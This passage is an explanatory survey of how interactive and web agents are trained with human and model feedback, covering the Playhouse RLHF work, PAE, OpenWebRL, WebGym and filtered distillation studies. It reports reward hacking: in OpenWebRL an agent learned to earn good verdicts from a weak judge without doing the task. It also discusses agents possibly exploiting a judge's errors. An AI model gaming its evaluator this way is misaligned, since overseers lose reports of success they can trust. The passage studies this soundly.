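In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), people first played as setters with an agent trained by imitation. In some episodes, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed back control. These episodes contain both a mistake and its correction.

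Raters then watched recordings of the agent and of human solvers, together with the dialogue. They could move backwards and forwards through a recording and mark any moment as positive or negative. A positive mark meant that the solver had completed the instruction or made progress towards it, and a negative mark meant a clear mistake or something irrelevant. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the guidelines listed picking up the duck and entering the bedroom as positive, and picking up something else or knocking over other objects as negative. Raters also marked what the solver said, including any question it asked the setter.

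Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, these episodes add up to about three and a half years of play. Most episodes had only one rater.

Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two answers to the same question is better. Playhouse episodes differ in their rooms, instructions and dialogue, so comparing two of them makes little sense. The team instead had raters compare moments within the same episode. A positive mark between two moments means that the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark means they prefer the earlier one.

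### From marks to a reward

The *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model* turns these preferences into a reward. It is a network that takes in everything the solver has seen, heard and said up to time $t$ and outputs a number $U_t$, the utility of the situation. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of preferences gives the probability that someone prefers the later of two moments, $t_2$, to the earlier one, $t_1$, as $\sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for a pair of moments depends on the marks between them:

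$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{if all are positive} \\ -\log \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{if all are negative} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are none.} \end{cases}$$

The third line, with a constant weight $C$, keeps the utility steady while nothing of note happens. Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

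$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

Suppose the agent picks up the orange duck, drops it in the hallway, then picks it up again and puts it on the shelf. To keep the example short, suppose also that the rater marks only the first pick-up, the drop and the final placement. A trained network might output these utilities:

| Moment | Mark since the previous moment | Utility | Reward since the previous moment |
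| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent touches the duck | | 0 | |
| The agent is carrying the duck | positive | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| The duck is on the hallway floor | negative | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| The duck is on the shelf | positive | 2.5 | +2.2 |

For the first two moments, the model predicts that a rater prefers the later one with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the utilities were equal, the loss would be 0.69, and training would push them apart. The rewards add up to 2.5, the last utility minus the first. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck would earn nothing in total if the utility returned to the same value each time.

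Training uses only three of the six possible pairs in this table, the ones between neighbouring moments. It leaves out the other three because each has both a positive and a negative mark between its two moments. The excluded pairs include the untouched duck and the duck on the shelf, so the network has to learn from smoother episodes that the finished task is better than the start.

In about a third of the training episodes, the team also created artificial failures by swapping in another episode's instruction or another solver's words. ACTRCE's training also included instructions that the agent had not fulfilled. Without such examples, a network could learn to reward busy, purposeful movement regardless of the instruction. The team also tried a network that predicted the marks directly. Using its predictions as rewards improved the agent too, but significantly less.

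### Training on the reward

The team could not have people give fresh instructions throughout reinforcement learning, which needs far too many attempts. They used *setter replay* instead:

1. They take a recorded episode and rebuild the house as it was at the start.
2. The recorded setter moves and types exactly as before, while the agent acts freely.
3. The reward model outputs a reward for each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent.
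4. The agent also continues to imitate human solvers, which helps to keep its behaviour close to theirs.

A replayed setter can't respond to anything the agent does. According to the guidelines, "The white or the red one?" is a good question when the setter has asked for a ball, but an agent that asked it in this training would never get an answer.

After this training, the agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, or 92–93% of the human rate. MIA's rate of "over 70%" is only roughly comparable, because the new agent also had a somewhat larger network. On the team's scripted test of placing one object next to another, imitation stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. The agent also did better than an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. It improved less at answering questions than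 at moving objects.

To test whether human judgements were needed, the team also trained an agent on the true rewards from their six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had made up.

The team acknowledges a weakness in the learned reward. Raters judge what is easy to see at the moment, and every mark counts equally. If an agent has to take a vase off a full shelf to make room for the duck, a rater may mark this as a mistake, and the agent may learn to avoid a necessary step. The training settings also favour quick rewards, because a reward 25 steps ahead counts for only 36% of its value. If the agent made decisions at MIA's rate of 3.75 per second, 25 steps would take less than seven seconds.

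### Two rounds of building towers

A reward model trained on one agent's behaviour may be wrong about behaviour that agent never showed. In an early example, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* trained a network to predict raters' verdicts, using only episodes with human solvers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 82% on human episodes but 62% on the best agent's. Guessing would give 50%. The reward model therefore needs new examples as training changes the agent.

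The team tested repeated rounds of feedback on a single task, building towers. People asked the imitation-trained agent to build towers from various objects in various places, and raters marked the resulting 55,000 episodes. The team trained a reward model on these episodes and used it to train a new agent. That agent played another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. The team then updated the reward model on both sets and used it to train a second agent. Each new agent scored higher than the one before, and the second scored higher than people.

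At five minutes each, the 121,000 episodes come to about 10,000 hours of play for this one kind of task, not counting the raters' time. The result shows that a second round of feedback can help, but not how long the improvement would continue or whether it would carry over to a broad mix of tasks.

### How often people were right

In the 2020 study, 88% to 92% of individual verdicts on human episodes matched the majority verdict, depending on whether raters were judging the setter or the solver. These figures overstate how much the raters agreed, because each rater's verdict counts towards the majority. Three raters deciding by coin toss would match their own majority 75% of the time.

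A better test checks raters' verdicts on episodes whose correct labels are known. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), raters had a balanced accuracy of close to 90% on such episodes. If raters accept 90% of successes and 10% of failures, then 69% of the episodes they accept are real successes when the agent succeeds 20% of the time, and 92% are when it succeeds 57% of the time. By raising the agent's success rate, imitation therefore makes human verdicts more reliable as training data as well as more informative.

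The team also reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the robot | 2 |
| The rater was too strict | 15 |
| The task or answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

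In 41 of the 100 cases, the problem was with the judgement rather than the player. Some raters rejected a row of potted plants because one was lying on its side, and others disagreed about whether an object was pink. The review included only attempts already judged unsuccessful, so it could find false negatives but couldn't measure how often raters accepted failures, which is the more harmful error.

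Asking several people helps with some of these errors. If five raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 99% of the time. The SIMA 2 project later collected five ratings per video. A majority vote helps less with a cushion that half of the raters would call pink, because their mistakes about it aren't independent.

### Live play and recorded tests

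Live testing was slow. The team used about 2,200 episodes to test each agent. An average five-minute episode contained 3.5 instructions, so testing one agent on roughly 7,700 instructions took more than 180 hours of play.

The *Standardised Test Suite* replaced most live play with recordings. The team chose 160 moments from games between people, such as when a setter asks the solver to touch a candle with a pillow. The computer replays the episode up to that moment, and then the agent takes over. The agent makes ten attempts from each starting point, and raters mark the videos as successes or failures. This took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play needed. The resulting ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live play, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for how well an agent predicted human actions.

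The recorded test ranks agents well, but its scores aren't interchangeable with those from live play. The scores differed little for the best agent of 2020, which succeeded 57% of the time in recorded tests and 59% in live play. The team suggests that a live setter may step out of the agent's way, which a replayed one can't do. The gap was much larger for people. Average players succeeded about 73% of the time in the Standardised Test Suite, while human solvers succeeded about 95% of the time in live play, based on the reported ratios. The suite has time limits and deliberately includes difficult instructions, and its raters did not take part in the game. In live play, the setter also judged the result and may have been more forgiving.

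The team compared the tower-building agent with human players in a recorded test of this kind. Some contractors don't try, and skilled players scored close to 100% on the original suite, so beating the average contractor is easier than "better than humans" suggests.

### Easier instructions for weaker agents

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also found that setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, perhaps without noticing. The team describes the shift as subtle, but even a modest shift can distort a comparison between agents.

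Suppose a weak agent succeeds on 70% of easy instructions and 20% of hard ones, and a strong agent on 90% and 60%. If both receive equal numbers of each, they succeed 45% and 75% of the time. If setters instead give the weak agent easy instructions 80% of the time, its success rate rises to 60% although its abilities haven't changed, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 15. Setters also hide an agent's progress over time if they give it harder tasks as it improves.

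The team raises this as a measurement problem, but it would affect training data in the same way. Out of 100 instructions from the easier mix, the weak agent succeeds at 56 easy tasks and 4 hard ones. Hard tasks would then make up 7% of the successes used for filtered behaviour cloning, compared with 22% under the even mix. A reward model would have little basis for judging attempts at hard instructions, because raters would see few of them. If the team later replayed these episodes for practice, the agent would again mostly get tasks it could already do.

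Easier instructions can help training, and GLIDE-RL deliberately adjusts its tasks to the agent. But an adaptive teacher has to make the tasks harder again as the agent improves, and people may not do so at the right pace.

Random prompts limit the shift, because a setter told to ask for a row of objects can't ask the agent to walk to the door instead. Using a fixed set of recorded instructions removes the shift from the test. For the feedback study, the team also took test instructions from episodes in which they had told setters to challenge the agent.

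*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares an agent trained with replayed human setters to one trained with a model that imitated human setters and made up its own instructions. The two did equally well in live play and on an easier recorded test, but the agent trained with the model setter did significantly worse on these harder instructions.

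## Web agents that practise tasks proposed and judged by another model

In the Playhouse, people made up the instructions and judged the results, which took years of play. Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), the system behind the kettle example, gives both jobs to a vision-language model. Zhou and colleagues, who released it in December 2024, wanted to know whether an agent can improve by practising model-written instructions, and whether the improvement carries over to tasks written by people.

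### From a website's name to 100,000 orders

In the main experiments, the instructor was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Zhou and colleagues gave it one sample task, to find the price and specifications of Apple's latest Mac Studio, and asked it for 25 more for a named website. They used the same prompt for 13 well-known sites, including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News, changing only the site's name, and collected about 100,000 tasks.

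The prompt also sets limits on the orders, which must not depend on the user's location or the current time, must not require signing in, and should take at least three to seven steps. The judge must be able to tell whether the agent succeeded from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, because those are what it will see. An order to compare the prices of five kettles, each on its own page, would break this rule because the last three screenshots would not show the first prices. Such rules make the verdicts more reliable, but they also keep the agent from practising longer tasks that users may well want.

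A site's name is less informative when the site is obscure. Zhou and colleagues also trained agents on three self-hosted sites: a copy of OpenStreetMap, a forum called PostMill and a shop called OneStopMarket. For the forum and the shop, the prompt forbids tasks that change anything on the site, so an agent could practise finding a product but not buying it. For the map, they added three hand-written sample tasks to set the difficulty.

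They also tried giving the instructor ten screenshots of each site, taken while they carried out typical tasks themselves. This helped prevent impossible orders, such as the one for cinema showtimes on a map. On the map tests, the agent's success rate was 21.7% with the screenshots and 19.5% without them, a difference of two or three tasks out of 108. On the other two sites there was almost no difference. The agent did succeed much more often on its practice orders for the map when the instructor had the screenshots, so it wasted fewer attempts.

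### A head start from a stronger agent

The agents were two versions of LLaVa-1.6, an open vision-language model, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Without further training, they succeeded on 0% and 0.9% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on live websites, so almost none of their attempts would have passed the filter.

Zhou and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Sonnet attempt 11,220 tasks on 85 other websites and trained both agents to copy what it did. They kept every attempt, although Claude judged only 25% of them successful, so the agents' first training set included roughly 8,400 failures. Presumably even a failed attempt teaches an agent how to format an action and which kinds of button exist. This initial training raised the 7B agent's score on WebVoyager to 14.9%.

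It didn't carry over well to the self-hosted sites. For example, a commercial map service can handle a search for "pittsburgh to new york", while the OpenStreetMap copy returns nothing. The researchers added 3,000 more Claude attempts on each of the three sites, with a success rate of 27%. The agent had therefore already been trained to copy a stronger agent on these sites before it practised on them, and all of PAE's gains come on top of that training.

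### The practice rounds

In each round, the agent makes 4,096 attempts on the public sites, or 2,048 on the self-hosted ones. It can click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google or submit an answer.

The judge, again Claude 3 Sonnet, has to give its reasons before its verdict. Its prompt states that the agent may well make up an answer, and that any claim missing from the screenshots makes the attempt a failure. Near misses, such as finding a similar place instead of the one in the task, also count as failures. The agent then makes four training passes over the accepted attempts (two for the self-hosted sites) while Claude stays unchanged, and the next round begins.

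To test whether the agent's written reasoning matters, Zhou and colleagues trained a version that output only actions. This version also improved on the practice tasks, according to the judge, but did significantly worse than the full version on the human-written test tasks. An agent's progress on its instructor's tasks can therefore poorly predict its progress on the tasks people ask for.

### What the agents gained

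WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks on 15 sites, but changes to the flight and hotel booking sites had made their tasks impossible, leaving 557 tasks on 13 sites. The second test, WebArena Easy, has 208 tasks on the three self-hosted sites, where programs check the results.

It is "easy" because Zhou and colleagues rewrote the 100 forum and shop tasks. On the original versions, the 7B agent with its head start scored 1.4% and 5.8%, and about half of these successes were false positives from the ground-truth checking programs. The agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on impossible tasks, where that was the expected answer.

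The table gives success rates in per cent. Those for the agents that practised are running averages over the training rounds.

| Agent | WebVoyager | 85 other sites | WebArena Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, head start only | 14.9 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| 7B, after practice with Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.3 | 16.3 | 24.6 |
| 7B, after practice with Qwen2VL-72B | 23.6 | 15.9 | 26.0 |
| 7B, after practice with Qwen2VL-7B | 21.7 | 13.7 | 23.1 |
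| 34B, head start only | 22.2 | 16.1 | |
| 34B, after practice with Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0 | 21.4 | |
| Claude 3 Sonnet as agent | 42.4 | 25.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2VL-72B as agent | 22.6 | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2VL-7B as agent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.5 |

With Claude as instructor and judge, practice raised the 7B agent's success rate by 7.4 points on WebVoyager and 6.6 points on WebArena Easy. (The paper's text gives 10.8 points for WebArena Easy, which doesn't match its table.) The 34B agent gained 10.8 points on WebVoyager. After practice, the 7B agent did as well on WebVoyager as the 34B agent had before practice. The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' 2025 version reports a relative improvement of around 50%, which fits both agents' results on WebVoyager, but the relative improvement on WebArena Easy is 37%.

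The 7B agent improved on ten of the 13 WebVoyager sites and got slightly worse on three. On the sports site ESPN, its success rate fell from 5.1% to zero, a difference of only two tasks, since each site has about 43. On WebArena Easy, more than half of the improvement came from the shopping site, where the success rate rose from 25.4% to 42.3%.

The two agents also improved in different ways. Before practice, the smaller one often made up answers. Asked for the trade-in value of an iPhone 13 Pro Max, it gave a detailed reply without opening a page that showed the value. Practice reduced the rate of such errors from 37% to 23%. The larger agent more often had a sensible plan but pressed the wrong button, and practice reduced the rate of these errors from 45% to 21%. In one example, the 7B agent before practice tried to search Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by typing into the wrong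 element, but after practice it chose the search bar.

The 85 other sites test whether practice helps on websites where the agent never practised. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks for them, and both agents improved. Zhou and colleagues call these websites unseen, but both agents had already learned from the demonstrations Claude made on the same 85 sites for the head start. The result shows that practice on some sites helps on others, but it doesn't measure how the agents would do on a website that is new to them.

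### Can the training judge also mark the exam?

Claude 3 Sonnet judged the practice attempts and produced the WebVoyager scores, so those scores would also have risen if training had taught the agent to exploit Claude's mistakes.

WebArena Easy is the best evidence against this explanation, because its scores don't depend on Claude's judgements. The WebVoyager column also offers some evidence. The agent trained on Qwen2VL-7B's verdicts could not have learned weaknesses peculiar to Claude as a judge, yet Claude gave it 21.7%, almost the same score as the agent trained on Claude's own verdicts. Both agents could still have learned weaknesses that the two judges share.

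The researchers also checked Claude's verdicts against those of human annotators, who saw every screenshot and action instead of only the last three screens. The two disagreed on 8.6% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues break the verdicts down as follows:

| | Claude rejects | Claude accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reject | 70.8% | 4.2% |
| People accept | 4.4% | 20.6% |

Claude's precision was therefore 83% (20.6 out of 24.8), so about one in six of the attempts it accepted had failed. Its false positive rate was 5.6% and its false negative rate was 17.6%. The audit covered several models, some much stronger than the agent being trained. If the same error rates applied to the 7B agent at the start of training, when it succeeded about 15% of the time, 28% of its accepted attempts would have failed.

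Claude was much better at scoring whole systems than individual attempts. The success rates it gave the models differed from the human ones by 1.7% on average, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out. In the table above, people accepted 25.0% of attempts and Claude accepted 24.8%. To explain the 7B agent's gain of 7.4 points, Claude's errors would have to favour the trained agent by more than four times the average difference. That seems unlikely, although later audits of other web judges have found higher error rates.

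### Judging without being able to do the task

The audit supports PAE's assumption that a model can judge a web task better than it can perform it, at least for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude completed 42.4% of the WebVoyager tasks as an agent. As a judge, it recognised 94% of failures and 82% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while an agent that clicks at random almost never succeeds.

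A better test is to use a poor agent as both instructor and judge. Qwen2VL-7B, an open model, completed only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks. In both roles, it still raised the 7B LLaVa agent's success rate from 18.0% to 23.1%, a gain of about 11 tasks out of 208. Programs checked these results. The agent received only tasks and success judgements from Qwen2VL-7B and never saw how it would act, so it can't have improved by copying it. The agent was already better than its instructor before practice and still improved, so an instructor's own skill at acting doesn't set an upper limit on the agent's.

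Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gains come from this gap between judging and acting, not from imitating a stronger model. That is fair for the practice rounds, but every run started with an agent trained on Claude's demonstrations, and every trained agent remained below Claude's own success rate. The experiment doesn't show that a weak model could train a capable agent from scratch, or that practice could take an agent past the best model involved in its training.

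The researchers also replaced the instructor and the judge at the same time, so good instructions may have made up for poor verdicts, or the reverse. The human audit covered Claude's verdicts, so we don't know how often Qwen2VL-7B's were right.

The averages also hide large differences between sites. On the self-hosted shop, the agent reached 42.3% with Claude as instructor and judge but only 28.6% with Qwen2VL-7B, a difference of about seven tasks out of 50. On Google Search, it scored 9.3% before practice, 23.3% after practice with Claude, and 3.0% after practice with Qwen2VL-7B. On other sites, including the forum and the recipe site Allrecipes, it did better with Qwen2VL-7B. Some of this variation is chance, but the instructor may matter more than the similar averages suggest.

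How much easier judging is than acting probably also depends on the task. The Qwen models failed mostly because they couldn't operate the websites, which a judge doesn't need to do, so judging these tasks should be much easier than doing them. The difference is smaller when the reasoning is the hard part. For example, one WebVoyager task asks the agent to convert 12 pounds of the chemical 4-cyanoindole to molar units and give its composition. A judge that can't work this out can check whether the answer appears on the screen, but not whether the agent looked up the right thing.

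Zhou and colleagues themselves seem unsure about weak judges. They list as limitations that open models hallucinated too much to be reliable judges and that they had to use proprietary models instead. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen results.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent with GRPO and tried Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, as its judge. The agent learned to get good verdicts without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. Its rewards in training were higher than with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge, but its success rate in tests was substantially lower. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B completed 61.3% of WebVoyager tasks as an agent, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2VL-7B, so a model's skill as an agent is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a judge in training.

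Yang and colleagues then trained an 8B judge on 12,500 attempts with GPT-4.1's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the one trained with GPT-4.1 as judge. Small models can therefore be good enough judges, but they may need training first. It's unclear why Qwen2VL-7B caused no such trouble in PAE. PAE's agent may have had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses, because its runs on the self-hosted sites lasted for roughly 20,000 to 30,000 attempts, compared with about 54,000 in OpenWebRL, and it learned only from accepted attempts.

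### Judging steps, outcomes or programs

Zhou and colleagues compared PAE's outcome judge with two alternatives on WebArena Easy, both also based on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The first was a step judge, which decided whether each action brought the agent closer to the goal. The agent imitated all the steps it approved, and ended up worse than before it started practising. In principle, judging each step provides much more information, because training can keep the nine good steps of an attempt that failed at the tenth and drop the detour from one that succeeded. But Zhou and colleagues found that the step judge hallucinated more often than the outcome judge and approved steps too readily.

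Judging a single step is harder than judging a finished attempt. Suppose an agent looking for a blue kettle opens the page of a red one. This may be a mistake, or a sensible way to check whether the product also comes in blue. Telling which requires knowing how the shop works and what else the agent could have done, whereas judging the finished attempt only requires checking the cart.

Generosity alone doesn't quite explain why the agent got worse. If the judge approved every step, the agent would be imitating its own behaviour. For actions $a$ drawn from the current policy,

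$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t, c)\big] = 0,$$

so on average the first training step would not move the policy in any direction. To do harm, the judge must have preferred the wrong steps, or repeated training on a limited sample of the agent's own output must have damaged it. Russo's result on negative correlation predicts the first effect. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't rule out step judges in general. Zhou and colleagues used one in place of the outcome judge, and didn't test one that only removes bad steps from attempts that the outcome judge has already accepted.

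The other alternative was to have Claude judge attempts by writing programs. Claude received three examples of WebArena's checks and wrote a similar check for each order, for instance by comparing the address of the final page with the correct one. It often made up an address that didn't exist. In the kettle example, the program might look for a page called "/cart/blue-kettle" when the shop's cart is at "/cart". The check would then fail every attempt, even one that put the right kettle in the cart.

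These are false negatives, which usually only make training take longer. Here they affected whole tasks rather than scattered attempts, so the agent could not learn from most tasks, and it did worse than with the outcome judge. A model writing such a program has to predict what success will look like on a site it may know only by name, while an outcome judge can look at the result.

### Where such agents stand in 2026

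PAE's scores come from 2024 models. Its 34B agent scored 33.0% on WebVoyager, more than ten points above the best open model in the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, scored 50.5%.

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, kept the basic method and improved the tasks. Their nearly 300,000 tasks draw on ten earlier collections, including 128,499 proposed tasks from PAE. For each task, GPT-4o lists the facts that a correct result must satisfy, so the judge has something definite to check and doesn't have to guess a web address. The system also splits hard tasks into easier ones, so that an agent too weak for the full task can still earn some rewards. For example, one task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition and has nine facts to satisfy. The system splits it into five smaller tasks with three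 to seven facts each.

Bai and colleagues point out that PAE's tasks may be ill-posed or impossible. Splitting tasks into smaller ones doesn't solve this, because the smaller tasks are only sure to make sense if the original did. Still, training on the collection raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, while GPT-5-Thinking scored 29.8% without that training. Each test task comes from a different website, none of which appears in training, so this is a much cleaner test of performance on new websites than PAE's 85 sites.

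OpenWebRL reached higher scores with a smaller model and far fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues first trained a 4B model on only 412 successful demonstrations from a larger open model, then had it practise about 2,200 tasks from WebGym. GPT-4.1 judged the attempts using the history of the agent's actions, recent screenshots and the final answer. The judging cost about $545 for a typical run.

| OpenWebRL's 4B agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
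| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% |
| After the demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After practice | 74.1% | 67.0% |

Practice improved the agent more than the demonstrations did on both benchmarks. An agent that started with 1,900 demonstrations, selected less carefully, soon stopped improving during practice and ended up performing worse than the one that started with 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much imitation leaves an agent less able to change.

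The 74.1% isn't directly comparable with PAE's 33.0%, because the websites have changed, the list of tasks is different, and the newer agent had 30 steps instead of ten. WebVoyager is also becoming too easy to distinguish the best agents. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a 9B model a score of 90.8% on another updated version of the benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

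## Copying a teacher's own filtered demonstrations

OpenWebRL's agent copied 412 demonstrations from a larger model and then practised. Some developers skip the practice. A strong model, the *teacher*, sets and performs the tasks, and a judge removes the failed attempts. The agent, or *student*, learns only by imitating the rest.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a web agent this way, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, as the student. On WebArena, the full version of the test behind PAE's WebArena Easy, the teacher succeeded 51% of the time and the untrained student 31%. At these rates, if a judge accepted 85% of successes and 15% of failures, 86% of the teacher's accepted attempts would be real successes, compared with 72% of the student's, so the teacher's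 attempts would be cleaner training data.

### Tasks with a hint for the judge

Lù and Reddy modelled their method on the way people build test sets for web agents, where one person writes the tasks, another carries them out and a third checks the results. Gemini 3 Pro did all three jobs:

1. **Explore.** It browsed six self-hosted sites (a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a shop, the shop's administration panel, a wiki and a map). It did this in the role of 250 invented people, such as a data scientist who likes hiking.
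2. **Write tasks.** From each of these 1,500 explorations it wrote two instructions, each with a hint describing what success would look like.
3. **Attempt.** The site returned to its starting state, and Gemini attempted the task with only the instruction. It had neither the hint nor the record of its exploration.
4. **Judge.** Gemini then received the instruction and hint, the list of actions with the reasoning behind them, the first and last screenshots, and a text version of the final page.

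One forum task was to find a post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on the value of "texture and grit". The judge's hint was to look for the agent's comment on the post's page. Gemini had visited the site before it wrote a hint, so it could refer to posts and products that existed, whereas Claude often made up web addresses when it wrote checking programs in the PAE study. A hint in words also doesn't need an exact match. But a loose hint can let failures through, because a judge that only looked for a comment on the page would accept one that had nothing to do with texture.

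### Three questions before the verdict

The judge answers four questions about each attempt: whether the agent went round in loops, whether it did anything unnecessary with unintended side effects, how efficiently it worked, and finally whether it succeeded.

Lù and Reddy put the question about success last so that the judge's verdict can take its answers about loops and side effects into account. Each word a language model generates depends on the ones before it, so if "successful" came first, the later answers would tend to fit that verdict. This explanation is plausible, but Lù and Reddy didn't test the same judge with the questions in another order.

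Only the judge's answer on success decides whether an attempt stays in the dataset, so an attempt with side effects and a poor mark for efficiency can still become training data. The judge accepted 2,322 of the 3,000 attempts (77%), with an average of seven steps each. The student trained on Gemini's reasoning as well as its actions.

### What the student gained

The table gives success rates in per cent. Programs, not Gemini, check the results on all five benchmarks.

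| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (the training sites, with tasks written by people) | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that involve images) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| WorkArena L1 (basic tasks in business software) | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| WorkArena++ L2 (longer tasks in the same software) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| MiniWoB (short exercises, such as entering a time) | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

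On WebArena, the student matched an untrained model three times its size. Its largest gain was on WorkArena L1, whose software did not appear in training. Lù and Reddy think the student learned general skills such as filling in forms. But the gain was uneven. Of about 60 additional successes, 35 came from ordering items from a catalogue, which resembles using the shop in the training data. The student completed only one of 60 list-filtering tasks, the same as before.

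The student stayed below its teacher on every benchmark. But a student trained this way can outperform its teacher, because filtering can leave it with better data than the teacher's average attempt. Lù and Reddy cite an earlier system, InSTA, in which a student with 1.7 billion parameters outperformed a teacher with 235 billion.

### What the filter and the hints contributed

Lù and Reddy also trained the student on altered versions of the dataset and tested each on WebArena's 381 test tasks.

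| Training data | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted attempts | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| Accepted and rejected attempts | 2,999 | 37.0% |
| Some of the accepted attempts | 715 | 37.0% |
| Accepted by the judge with hints | 600 | 37.8% |
| Accepted by the judge without hints | 600 | 35.4% |
| All accepted attempts, without the reasoning | 2,322 | 33.6% |

Adding the rejected attempts hurt the student as much as removing more than two-thirds of the accepted ones. The student trained on all the attempts still scored six points higher than before training, so copying Gemini helped even without a judge.

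The evidence for the hints is weaker, because their 2.4-point gain amounts to only nine tasks. The student trained on 600 attempts also did slightly better than the one trained on 715, which shows how much these figures can vary by chance.

Removing the hints changed 632 of 2,968 verdicts, or 21%, though some would probably have changed if the same judge had run again. It's unclear whether the hints made the judge stricter, because Lù and Reddy describe 144 of the changed verdicts in contradictory ways. They say these were acceptances that became rejections without the hint, but also call them false positives that the hints helped to catch, which would mean the hints turned acceptances into rejections. If the first description is right, the other 488 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance when the hints were removed, and a judge without hints would accept roughly 90% of attempts. If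 the second is right, it would accept about two-thirds. Lù and Reddy haven't compared these verdicts with human ones, which could show which judge was more accurate, so the precision of their dataset is unknown.

### When almost every attempt passes

The filter removed even less in *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), which tests whether agents can cope when a website changes. Ishmam and Marino built a wiki, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. Their teacher made 768 attempts at the training tasks, and the judge removed 11. The other 757 (98.6%) became training data.

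Such a high rate could mean that the teacher is strong, that the tasks are easy or that the judge is lenient. If $p$ is the teacher's true success rate and $q$ the share of attempts that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{false negative rate})}{q} \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

Lù and Reddy's judge accepted 77% of attempts. The dataset could contain only successes if Gemini really succeeded that often. But if it succeeded only 51% of the time, as it did on WebArena, at most 66% of the accepted attempts would be successes, and the judge would have accepted more than half of the failures.

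The truth is probably somewhere in between, because Gemini's own tasks seem to be easier on some sites. On the shop, it succeeded in 81% of its own tasks according to its own verdicts, but in only 34% of the human-written tasks according to the checking programs. One of its own tasks was to put a suitable laboratory notebook in the cart and go to the checkout, and several products might qualify. On the forum, it succeeded in 69% of its own tasks and 75% of the human-written ones. A judge that was equally lenient on every site would not by itself produce this pattern.

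In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino gave the teacher the desired answer to each task and a step-by-step plan that a model had drafted and a person had refined. The tasks were hard without this help, as the untrained students succeeded in at most 29% of the test tasks. There is little sign that the judging was lenient, since checking programs and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed on 99.87% of the teacher's attempts. But so few attempts failed that a judge that accepted everything would have agreed nearly 99% of the time.

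If success means giving the right answer, a teacher that has already been given the answer can pass without finding it on the site. The plan should lead the teacher through the right pages, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it visited them. Lù and Reddy avoided this problem by withholding the hint from Gemini while it acted.

Removing 11 attempts can't account for much of what a student learns. The content of the demonstrations matters far more. Qwen-3 4B improved from 20.4% to 37.7% when it copied the teacher's reasoning, plans, notes and actions, but fell to 18.5% when it copied only the actions. A version of the same model that already produced long reasoning declined slightly even with the full text, from 28.8% to 27.4%. Ishmam and Marino suspect that the teacher's way of reasoning didn't match the student's.

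### What a success filter leaves in

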